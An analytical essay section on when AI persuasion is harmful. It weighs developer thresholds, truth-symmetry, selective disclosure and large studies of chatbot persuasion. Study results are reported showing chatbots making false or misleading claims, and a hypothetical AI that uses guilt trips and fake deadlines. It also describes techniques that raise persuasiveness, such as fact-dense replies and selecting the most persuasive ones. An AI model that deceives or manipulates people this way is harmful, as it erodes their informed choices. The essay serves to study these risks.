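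| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Under these rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. It had to stop developing a model whose risk remained critical.

The first three levels do not depend on method. A model could be rated high for being very good at either lying or explaining the evidence. OpenAI also placed its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) in the persuasion category. A large shift in opinion could therefore be a warning sign of persuasion or manipulation, but it would not show which had occurred. The critical level is different because it involves people acting against their natural interest, which sounds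 like a kind of harm.

### The argument from scale and control

The reasoning behind these levels is partly economic. OpenAI pointed out that strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one doorstep conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce persuasive content, up to its own level of ability, almost for free.

Suppose a volunteer campaigning for the rail line has 300 conversations and moves 3 in every 100 people from "no" to "yes", changing nine votes. A chatbot could be just as honest and no more persuasive, yet change 30,000 votes by talking to a million people. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, so the chatbot would overturn any "no" lead smaller than 60,000.

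The second half of the argument is about control. Among a thousand volunteers canvassing for a campaign, some will refuse to use a line they think is misleading, and some may quit if they dislike the campaign's direction. A thousand copies of a chatbot will follow the same instructions, and whoever controls those instructions can change them overnight. So even if the company behaves well now, the public depends on it continuing to do so. Residents of a town whose only newspaper has a fair-minded owner are in a similar position, and they can reasonably want a second newspaper.

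The argument is weaker if the no campaign can rent the same chatbot, but cheap access to chatbots does not guarantee an even contest. One side may have a better model or more data about voters, or the company that runs the chatbot may favour an outcome.

### Where the developers' thresholds stand

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks only risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and that many of its risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle them through its Model Spec, restrictions on using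 its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable fits persuasion poorly, because opinion can shift over months and voters can sometimes reverse a bad decision. But a model at the old critical level would surely have been able to cause severe harm. Although persuasion also needs a response from society, developers still need to know how persuasive their models are. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk category.

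In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By then, harmful manipulation had returned in the separate governance framework, but without the old levels. In that framework, OpenAI sets out three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, since testing a model can't reveal who will later use it to run thousands of fake accounts, but monitoring starts only once people have access to the model.

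Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches it if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. The company reviews the case for safety before publicly releasing any model that reaches such a level. A representative told Axios that the company's new tests for this ability included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

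This threshold combines both versions of the effect view with a condition about method. The model must be powerful, the expected harm must be severe, and the ability must be manipulative. An extremely persuasive model that gave only honest arguments would presumably not meet it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026, still listed harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. According to Flynn and colleagues' updated announcement, this version also added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to help the company notice less extreme risks sooner.

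### The good teacher

One objection to the power version is that it condemns good teachers. A teacher who explains evolution clearly may change the minds of nearly everyone in her class by giving them evidence they can question. If strong influence is harmful whatever the method, she does more harm than a colleague who explains it poorly.

Defenders can reply that a teacher reaches only thirty students at a time, and that those students will hear from other teachers. But that reply doesn't apply to a scientist whose evidence convinces a whole country that smoking causes cancer. She might well count as a country-wide change agent, and we should be glad of her influence. Critics can limit her power by checking her evidence and publishing their own, but a chatbot that gives its sources may be open to the same checks.

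Another reply is to count only influence that goes against people's interests, as OpenAI did at its critical level. This excludes the teacher and the scientist, but it is a return to the harm version, with the same difficulties.

The most convincing reply is that a threshold for persuasive power doesn't imply that anyone has acted wrongly. A pharmacist does nothing wrong by keeping morphine, but we still expect her to lock it up. Similarly, a developer could accept that every answer its model has given is honest and still limit who can use it for mass campaigns. This is a good reason to track persuasive power. It also means that we can't use power to distinguish harmful persuasion from honest argument, because safeguards may be appropriate for both.

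### The rail line again

The voter in Case A hears both sides from a chatbot. If she votes yes and the line turns out to be a disaster, a pure harm test would wrongly count the conversation against the chatbot. The AI Act would not, since the chatbot used no prohibited technique. Under the power version, one balanced conversation is also acceptable, but there is reason to worry if most of the electorate relies on the same chatbot, because the company that runs it can then decide which evidence millions of people see.

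In Case B, a human advocate gives her only the points in favour, all of them true. Article 5 doesn't apply unless he uses an AI system, so suppose that a chatbot delivers his leaflet. The chatbot's openness about whom it works for suggests lawful persuasion, but the missing drawbacks are harder to reconcile with the Commission's demand for information that supports an informed decision. Since accurate information can mislead, a regulator might find that the selection distorted her choice, but would still have to show significant harm. The power version depends on whether the advocate is talking to one voter or a million, so the same true points might be harmless from him and dangerous from the chatbot. That version doesn't establish whether either of them has been honest with her.

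A test that requires significant harm has trouble with Case C, in which the campaign's chatbot makes her feel guilty and lies about the deadline. The lie is a deceptive technique, and it may well impair her ability to make an informed decision. But if the line she is voting on is a good idea, it is hard to identify any significant harm, and even if it is a bad one, her single vote probably won't change the result. A regulator would have a stronger case if the chatbot deceived thousands of people and the result seriously harmed them. The power version has trouble too if the chatbot tries the same trick on a million people and only she falls for it. The chatbot then has very little power over public opinion, even though it lied to her about when she has to decide.

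## Drawing the line by truth: whether symmetric persuasion should count

A chatbot can sway public opinion honestly or dishonestly, so the third proposal is based on how its success depends on the truth. Suppose two chatbots each persuade a thousand voters to support the rail scheme. If the scheme were a bad idea, the first would have persuaded far fewer people, while the second would have persuaded just as many. Under the third proposal, only the second chatbot's persuasion is harmful.

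### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave this idea its best-known form in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He was responding to the journalist Tim Harford, who had argued that facts often fail to change minds and that engaging stories and documentaries might do better. Alexander objected that anyone can make a documentary. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos and who survived thanks to research the company paid for. If both hire good film-makers, he expects the films to be equally convincing whatever the facts are.

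Alexander calls such a tool a symmetric weapon, meaning it works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Violence and rhetoric are also symmetric; rhetoric worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because, at least in good conditions, people who are right can present stronger evidence, cite more experts and appeal to more compelling moral principles. People who use only symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence", for example because their side happens to have the better speaker that year.

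Alexander thinks a debate is worthwhile only if two people talk by choice and with respect, each accepts that they might be wrong, and they stick to an agreed question without an audience cheering them on. Very little political argument meets these conditions, but he gives an example from science. Two teams had reached opposite conclusions about whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them hold those beliefs more strongly. They ran a larger study together and found that it generally doesn't. Alexander thinks opponents will often help to build a fair test because each expects to win it.

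Alexander writes about "good guys" and "bad guys", which conflates being good with being right. A cynical lobbyist may have the facts on his side, and truth-symmetry concerns only the facts. It also doesn't require an even contest, so documentaries could be truth-symmetric even if the tobacco company had ten times the budget. Although Alexander says that logic done properly can prove only true things, a valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion, so debate favours the truth only if the people involved can check each other's premises.

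Alexander does not say that using symmetric weapons is wrong. He would shoot Stalin if he had the chance, even though it would be a coincidence that he, not Stalin, had the gun. He also thinks people should use rhetoric, if only because their opponents will. He objects that rhetoric gives no long-term reason to expect the truth to win. The third proposal therefore goes further than he does.

### Finnveden's measure

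Lukas Finnveden applied the distinction to AI in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means how people and institutions work out what is true. He compares an AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything, and wants the first to be high relative to the second because it is usually better for people to believe true things.

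Suppose a test has equal numbers of true and false claims. An AI that persuades people of 60 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones succeeds 40 per cent of the time overall, so its success rate is 1.5 times as high for true claims as for all claims. An AI that persuades people of 60 per cent of both has no such advantage, and it still wouldn't have one if it became more persuasive and succeeded with 90 per cent of both.

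Finnveden points out that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. This matters because developers can only train a model on feedback they can collect. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, with people reporting their opinions afterwards. Developers could tell from those reports which conversations changed people's minds, but not which left them better informed.

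To improve the balance, Finnveden suggests breaking an AI's argument into steps so that people can spot-check some of them. Listeners could then be more sceptical of unsupported statements while still accepting the supported ones. He also suggests testing whether people get better or worse at answering questions about a topic after talking to an AI about related topics. If they get worse, the AI may be misleading them, even if each of its statements looks acceptable. In 2024 he thought models were significantly more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found only limited evidence of this.

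### What being persuaded tells the listener

Suppose a listener hears 200 claims, half of them true, and doesn't know which are which. The speaker's method persuades her of 60 of the 100 true claims and 20 of the 100 false ones. She now believes 80 claims, of which 60 are true, so a claim that has persuaded her has a 75 per cent chance of being true. If the method had persuaded her of 60 true claims and 60 false ones, that chance would be 50 per cent, the same as for any claim she heard, so being persuaded of a claim would give her no evidence that it was true.

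The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true before she hears the argument, *t* the method's success rate for true claims and *f* its success rate for false ones. Once the method has persuaded her, the chance that the claim is true is:

(*p* × *t*) ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When the prior odds are even, this simplifies to *t* ÷ (*t* + *f*). The table compares three hypothetical methods on that assumption.

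| Success with true claims | Success with false claims | Success overall | Chance the claim is true if it persuades her | Chance the claim is true if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The third method persuades more than twice as often as the first but is much less informative. It gives her 90 true beliefs instead of 60, but also 90 false ones instead of 20. A method that rarely persuades can still be informative. If it succeeds for 3 per cent of true claims and 1 per cent of false ones, then when it does persuade somebody, there is again a 75 per cent chance that the claim is true.

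These figures describe only what she can infer from being persuaded. She may also have heard a cost estimate that she can look up. Her starting point also matters. If her doctor's recommendations are right nine times out of ten, a truth-symmetric bedside manner leaves the chance that a given recommendation is right at 90 per cent. She is then relying entirely on the doctor's judgement about what to recommend, because the doctor's manner doesn't help her spot the wrong recommendations.

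A method's success rates also depend on its audience. A list of references favours true claims if readers look them up, but if nobody checks them, it may only make the author seem learned. Calling a technique symmetric or asymmetric is therefore a simplification unless we also say who the audience is and what they can check.

### The case for counting it as harmful

People use the feeling of being convinced as a guide to what is true, and truth-symmetric persuasion makes that feeling useless. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young. It seemed obviously correct, but so did the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped being swayed back and forth by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, since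 Noah's flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit.

You can detect the problem this way without knowing the right answer. If five incompatible theories have each convinced you, at least four of them are false, so your sense of conviction is a poor guide to the truth in that field. Alexander decided to ignore arguments about ancient history and accept what professors of archaeology believe. In terms of the formula, he stuck with *p*.

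He thinks most people are right to do this most of the time, because otherwise any smooth talker could argue them into anything. But if everybody did it, nobody would discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Only people who let strange arguments move them can make that discovery, though they are also more likely to end up as followers of Velikovsky.

Truth-symmetric persuasion can therefore harm people who use honest methods. Suppose half the messages a listener receives use the method that succeeds for 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, and the other half use the method that succeeds for 90 per cent of both. She can't tell which method a message uses. Overall, the messages persuade her of 75 per cent of the true claims and 55 per cent of the false ones, so a claim that persuades her now has only a 58 per cent chance of being true. She has good reason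 to trust the honest speakers less, although they have done nothing differently. An account limited to how one speaker treats one listener would leave out this harm.

Barnes worries about a related effect on whole societies. Ideas already spread partly because their followers are good at spreading them, but being true also helps. If persuasion becomes much more effective, truth may have less influence on which ideas survive, and the ideologies whose followers push hardest for converts may do best. Barnes is unsure how likely this is. She argues that humans probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers, and she expects AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months to have more influence.

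The truth test also has some advantages over the other two proposals. In principle, an investigator could apply it without knowing an advocate's private motives. A scientist who warns a whole country about smoking would also pass it, because her evidence would have been much weaker if smoking were harmless.

### Why symmetry is not enough

The proposal would absurdly count clear prose as harmful, because clear prose helps writers whether they are right or wrong. A pleasant voice and a working microphone help speakers in the same way.

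A better version of the proposal would object to techniques that make being persuaded a weaker sign that the claim is true, rather than to every technique that helps both sides equally. Suppose true and false claims are equally common, and a mumbled speech persuades 30 listeners in 100 if its claim is true and 10 if it is false. Speaking clearly doubles these figures to 60 and 20, so the chance that a persuasive claim is true stays at 75 per cent. If flattery instead wins over another 30 listeners whether or not the claim is true, the figures become 60 and 40, and the chance falls to 60 per cent. Clear delivery lets more people respond to the argument, while flattery gives them an unrelated reason to agree. Clarity may even favour the truth, since gaps in a bad argument are easier to see in plain language. A confident manner could fall into either group, depending on whether listeners treat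 it as a substitute for evidence.

That still leaves manipulators who argue for true claims. Suppose an AI argues only for what it thinks is true, is nearly always right, and persuades people with guilt trips and invented deadlines. It would do extremely well on Finnveden's measure, since it persuades people of many true things and almost no false ones. But it wrongs the people it talks to, as Irving wrongs Tonya. We could say that its *techniques* are symmetric even though its record isn't, because the same guilt trip would work for a false claim. That gives the right verdict, but the test then applies to the technique rather than to how often people end up with true beliefs, which brings the proposal close to the method view.

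Many disagreements are also about values. Two voters might agree about what the rail line would cost and how many people would use it, but disagree about whether shorter journeys are worth higher taxes. Alexander seems to think that moral arguments can favour the right side, since he includes compelling moral principles among the advantages of being right. He may be right, but calculating a success rate for true moral claims would require a list of them, and the two sides would write different lists. The test can still help with the factual parts of the argument, such as how many accidents the line would prevent.

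Even with factual claims, somebody has to decide which are true. Finnveden thinks a law against blatant AI falsehoods could be good if the threshold were high and the judges were reasonable, but very bad if it became a tool for pushing political agendas. Barnes says that even a careful attempt to make AI truthful would probably lock in our existing biases and assumptions.

Researchers may be able to identify suspect techniques without judging the disputed claim itself. They could test techniques on questions with known answers, then be suspicious elsewhere of those that work as well for falsehoods as for truths. Finnveden proposes something similar for forecasting. Once the outcomes of medium-term forecasts are known, researchers can learn what sorts of argument lead people to accurate ones and apply the lessons to long-term forecasts. But he warns that the results may differ between technical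 questions and politically charged ones. For example, a listener who catches a false step in a proof may be much less alert when the conclusion suits her party.

Truth-symmetry is therefore a poor definition of harmful persuasion, because it includes some harmless persuasion and misses some manipulators. It works better as a reason to object to a particular technique, especially one that replaces evidence.

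### When argument favours the wrong side

Alexander's confidence in argument had weakened by the time of *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), in which he considers the possibility that rational debate sometimes favours falsehood. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* (2021) notes that the writer Davis Kingsley has also warned that a strategy can favour the wrong side. If true and false claims are equally common, and a method persuades people of 20 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones, a claim that persuades them has only a 25 per cent chance of being true, so they would do better to believe the opposite.

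Honest argument could get such a bad record in one way if the easy arguments point to one conclusion and the hard ones to another. At fifteen, Alexander thought minimum wages obviously helped the poor, because they gave poor people more money. At twenty, having learned some economics, he thought they obviously destroyed jobs. At twenty-five, a couple of studies changed his mind again, and by thirty he knew of large reviews supporting each side. He calls some questions *epistemic traps*, meaning that studying them makes people more wrong until they reach a point that perhaps nobody has reached yet.

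People may also have good reasons that they can't put into words. Many autistic people make repetitive movements, known as stimming, and can't explain why. Alexander says that a psychiatrist can easily argue such a patient into admitting that stimming does more harm than good, but the patient will hate the psychiatrist and go elsewhere to stim in peace. The psychiatrist has won the argument by offering reasons openly, but may still be wrong.

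Public debate also leaves little time for explanation. Alexander thinks the United States should pay members of Congress and other senior officials about $1 million a year. He estimates this would cost each person $2 in tax and repay that many times over if it attracted slightly better people. But he expects he would lose badly on Twitter to anyone who asked why he wanted to give money to millionaires while single mothers went hungry.

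His largest example is socialism in Britain around 1900, which he says was especially popular among clever people who knew a lot of economics. The first good arguments against central planning came about 25 years later, and much of the resistance at the time rested on vague loyalties to king, God and tradition. He thinks the people who reasoned most carefully were further from the truth. This example is less convincing than the others because he moves between socialism and communism, and few of the failures of Soviet communism count against every policy that British socialists wanted. It also works only if readers already agree with him about who was right, as he more or less admits.

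Alexander says he isn't giving up on reason. He recommends understanding traditions before abolishing them, trying changes on a small scale, and leaving unpopular ideas alone for a while in case their defenders find better arguments. His examples mean that, when applying the truth test, we can't assume open argument is truth-asymmetric. Whether it is depends on how much time and knowledge people have, and on whether they can follow the best arguments.

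### An honest AI that is wrong

An AI could meet every condition for honest argument and still lead people into error. Suppose it argues for 100 claims it believes, and 90 of them are true. If it persuades listeners 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, they end up with 81 true beliefs and 9 false ones. If it used a method that succeeds for 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, they would end up with 54 true beliefs and 2 false ones. With this weaker method, listeners use their own judgement to reject most of the false claims, but they also reject many true ones.

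Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For recipes and train times, most people would sensibly take the extra true beliefs. But for a decision a country can't reverse, 9 errors that nearly everyone accepts may be much worse than 2, particularly if everyone uses the same AI and so makes the same errors. Barnes suspects that some of the bigger risks from persuasion could arise even after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, because people may still not be wise enough to keep persuasion from distorting their thinking about what matters.

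In moral philosophy, for example, if a developer trained an AI on philosophers' ratings of its arguments, the AI would learn to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing, and no later experiment would reveal which ones were wrong. A reader commenting on Forethought's *AI for epistemics* thinks AI is improving quickly at mathematics, coding and plausible-sounding argument, where feedback is fast, but has been of little help with philosophy or long-term strategy. This is one person's impression, but there is reason to expect the pattern because training works best where somebody can check the answers.

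Accusing a sincere but mistaken AI of manipulation would be harsh. It has treated its listeners fairly, and a human expert who made the same mistake would deserve to be corrected rather than blamed. But the AI's developer would still have good reason to help people find its errors, for example by having it show its evidence and say how confident it is.

### Three conversations about the rail line

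Case C is easy for the truth test because the chatbot's guilt trip and false deadline would sway the undecided voter just as well if the rail line were a bad idea. The test handles the guilt trip better than some versions of the method view, because it doesn't depend on whether the pressure is hidden or whether she can still think. But symmetry can't be the whole objection. An honest reminder on the day of the vote that polls close tonight would also help a bad rail line as much as a good one, and there would be nothing wrong with it.

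In Case A, the chatbot gives her the evidence on both sides, which should make her more likely to vote yes if the line is a good idea than if it isn't. How much more likely depends on her. If the case for the line is simple and the case against it rests on a technical point about passenger forecasts, a balanced summary might still lead her to the wrong answer. The chatbot could reduce that risk by explaining the forecasts patiently and letting her ask questions. If she and her neighbour then vote differently because they disagree about taxes, the truth test can't be used to judge which of them the chatbot served better.

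Case B falls in between. Even a bad rail line has some true points in its favour, so an advocate who picks only those can produce a decent leaflet either way, but a good line should give him more to work with. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) similarly describes how true claims might be more persuasive because they have more and better evidence behind them. If his leaflet would persuade 60 voters in 100 when the line is good and 45 when it is bad, then a voter who started with even odds and is persuaded should put the chance that the line is good at about 57 per cent. She has learned something, but less than the leaflet's true statements might lead her to think.

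## Whether a one-sided case built from true statements is honest

The advocate's leaflet in Case B gives the voter only true points in favour of the rail line, and she can think about each one for as long as she likes. If the advocate does anything wrong, it must be in how he chose the points, which makes the leaflet a hard test for any account of honest argument.

### The prosecutor's investigation

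Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether someone can gain by controlling what a perfectly rational listener learns, even when the listener knows this is happening. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if she comes to think the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides whom to summon, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts, but the law then requires him to report the full outcome.

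A complete investigation would get the prosecutor 30 convictions per 100 defendants. He can get more with a cruder one that flags all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. If it flagged 40 of the innocent, only 43 per cent of the flagged defendants would be guilty, and she would acquit everyone.

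| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Flags 3 in 7 of the innocent | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Flags 4 in 7 of the innocent | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and correctly concludes that a flagged defendant is as likely to be innocent as guilty. She has no false beliefs, yet she reaches the correct verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as she would with no evidence. So a persuader can get his way through strategy alone, without deceiving anyone. The prosecutor also passes the truth test, because his investigation flags guilty people more than twice as often as innocent ones.

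It is hard to say that the prosecutor has wronged the judge. He has much more to answer for with the 30 innocent people who were convicted because he chose weak tests when better ones were available. A stricter standard of proof would protect most of them. In this example, his highest possible conviction rate is the prior chance of guilt divided by the judge's threshold. A judge who required 90 per cent certainty would convict at most 33 defendants in 100, of whom about 3 would be innocent.

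### When the listener can't see the selection

The advocate in Case B, unlike the prosecutor, can leave out things he already knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader can't conceal or distort a result once he has it. They point out that this is roughly the law for American prosecutors, because the Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that they must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also prove that letting the prosecutor withhold results changes nothing if the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he does report, roughly because she will treat a missing result as unfavourable to his case.

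A one-sided case built from true statements can mislead a listener who doesn't know what was left out. Suppose there are ten independent studies of whether the rail line is worth building, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and they split five against five. A voter who starts with even odds and hears about all ten should still have even odds. The advocate's leaflet describes only the five favourable studies. If she thinks those are the only ones, she should now be 88 per cent confident in the line. If she knows there are ten and that he would have mentioned any that helped him, she can infer that the other five were unfavourable and return to 50 per cent. The leaflet is the same and her reasoning is correct in both cases, so if she is misled, it is because she is wrong about how he selected the studies.

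Kamenica (2019) says that the theory concerns decision makers who understand how the information they receive was produced. Few people who pick up a leaflet understand this. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers an intermediate case, in which a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether it is the official one or a message chosen by the country's leader. A sensible firm would give such a report less weight, even when it was honest.

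The voter often isn't safe even when the other five studies are public, and Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a reason. He treats persuasion as a search through a set of facts for a selection that would raise the listener's belief in some claim above a given level. He proves that this problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a particular selection works is quick, but computer scientists widely believe that no method can find one quickly in every case. The search is hard because each fact can change the significance of the others, and 30 facts allow more than a billion selections. A listener may therefore easily follow an argument that she would never have put together herself, and she may not find the equally good argument against it.

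The proof concerns the hardest cases. Wojtowicz accepts that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, as with my ten studies, where each one counts either for or against the line. His listener also makes no allowance for someone having selected the facts, so she is more like the naive voter than the judge.

Language models may make this kind of search much easier. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to change a listener's position through strategic disclosure rather than deception. The most successful of the seven models tested, DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale in a single round, and by 1.27 points when it could adapt during an exchange. Training improved even a small model considerably. But the listener was itself a small language model, and the 45 human participants only judged whether its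 changes of mind were sensible, so this is weak evidence about how well the same tactics would work on people.

### Misleading people with true statements

An advocate can go further than leaving things out by paltering, which means using true statements to give someone a false impression. Suppose a buyer asks whether a roof leaks, and the seller answers that it hasn't let in a drop all summer, knowing that it hasn't rained. An advocate would be paltering if he told the voter that no new railway in the region had ever gone over budget, when the region had never built one.

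The seller chose his words so that the listener wouldn't ask another question, so it is a poor defence of his paltering to say, as people sometimes do, that she could have asked one and drew the false conclusion herself. He also fails the disclosure test, since he can't explain why he mentioned the summer without revealing that he meant to mislead her. Paltering seems to do the same process harm as lying, but the palterer can deny it more easily afterwards. Plain selection is less clear-cut, because an advocate may leave out the drawbacks without wanting the voter to think there are none.

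Persuaders who are able to lie appear to rarely palter without also lying. Jones and colleagues looked for misleading and false statements in conversations where a human or a language model tried to steer someone towards a particular answer. They found misleading statements in 37 per cent of the models' conversations and false ones in 51 per cent, compared with 25 and 49 per cent for human persuaders. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. Jones and colleagues note that misleading statements are harder to identify, so they may have missed some. I also expect more paltering from people who face penalties for lying, such as advertisers.

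### The defence of open advocacy

Few people would call a defence lawyer dishonest for not dwelling on the weaknesses of her client's case, since everyone in court knows her job and the prosecutor will bring up whatever she leaves out. Wojtowicz gives a more everyday example, in which an employer asks for at most three letters of recommendation. The employer presumably expects the applicant to choose people who like him.

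Wojtowicz's result also suggests a more positive argument for advocacy. If good arguments are hard to find but easy to check, it makes sense to have two motivated people search for them and a third person judge what they find, since an impartial investigator working alone might stop at the first plausible answer.

This defence depends on conditions that courts work hard to maintain but that referendum campaigns often lack. The rail advocate has no duty to disclose unfavourable studies. His opponents may have less money, or may never reach this voter. If they do reach her and describe the other five studies, she will return to even odds, whether or not she has ever thought about how campaigns select evidence. An opponent is therefore most valuable to the listeners who are worst at allowing for advocacy.

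The other condition is that listeners know the speaker's purpose and take it into account. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults, who each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot. It was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence, without revealing that goal. One group received no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third saw the same label, the position the chatbot would argue for, and its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

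Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the first group and 13.1 in the second, but by only 6.3 in the third. The AI label probably made no difference because at least 98 per cent of people in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. Learning the chatbot's purpose made people argue back more in their heads and rate the conversation as more manipulative. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign, although they were barely angrier.

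About half of the chatbot's influence therefore depended on people not knowing this. The researchers had told all three groups that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so naming the speaker's side may not be enough to make listeners wary. We can't tell how much of the difference came from revealing the chatbot's purpose and how much from revealing that it had been instructed to hide that purpose. An advocate who had never hidden his purpose might lose less support by stating it.

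EU law has so far focused on the less effective label. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The EU regulation on political advertising requires political advertisements to carry a label that says they are political and names their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say it doesn't cover chatbots.

People who know a speaker's purpose may still discount his claims too much or too little. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot was less persuasive when the researchers had portrayed it as politically biased, so the warning kept some people from accepting an accurate correction.

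I think the defence succeeds for Case B if the advocate is open about his role, doesn't palter, and either answers truthfully when the voter asks about the drawbacks or makes it clear that he is declining to answer. Then his leaflet is honest argument, though it gives her only part of the argument she needs. If he presents it as a neutral guide, he deceives her about how he chose the statements, even though they are all true.

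### What makes chatbots persuasive

A chatbot that sends people a stream of supporting facts is much like the advocate in Case B. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots, found that this approach works better than more obviously psychological ones. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

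Conversation mattered. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive when it talked to people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to it remained. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions:

| Change | Average effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | +1.59 |
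| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open-source models | +2.32 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Personalising the conversation | +0.43 |

The second row concerns post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness.

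The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would have the largest effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no reliable difference. At best, post-training raised persuasiveness by 51 per cent and prompting raised it by 27 per cent.

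Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Some models were given the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some were also given details such as age and political party, but no method of using this information added more than 1 point. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out her views before arguing, was less effective than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

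The successful methods all had high *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the explainable variation between conditions, and 75 per cent among models that companies had post-trained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a similar pattern among human persuaders, with the number of claims predicting success better than the number of words.

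Many of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 of them, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when its strategy was to supply information. It was also about 13 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Selecting replies for persuasiveness reduced the accuracy of open-source models too, though only by about 2 points.

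In the most persuasive conditions, the models moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

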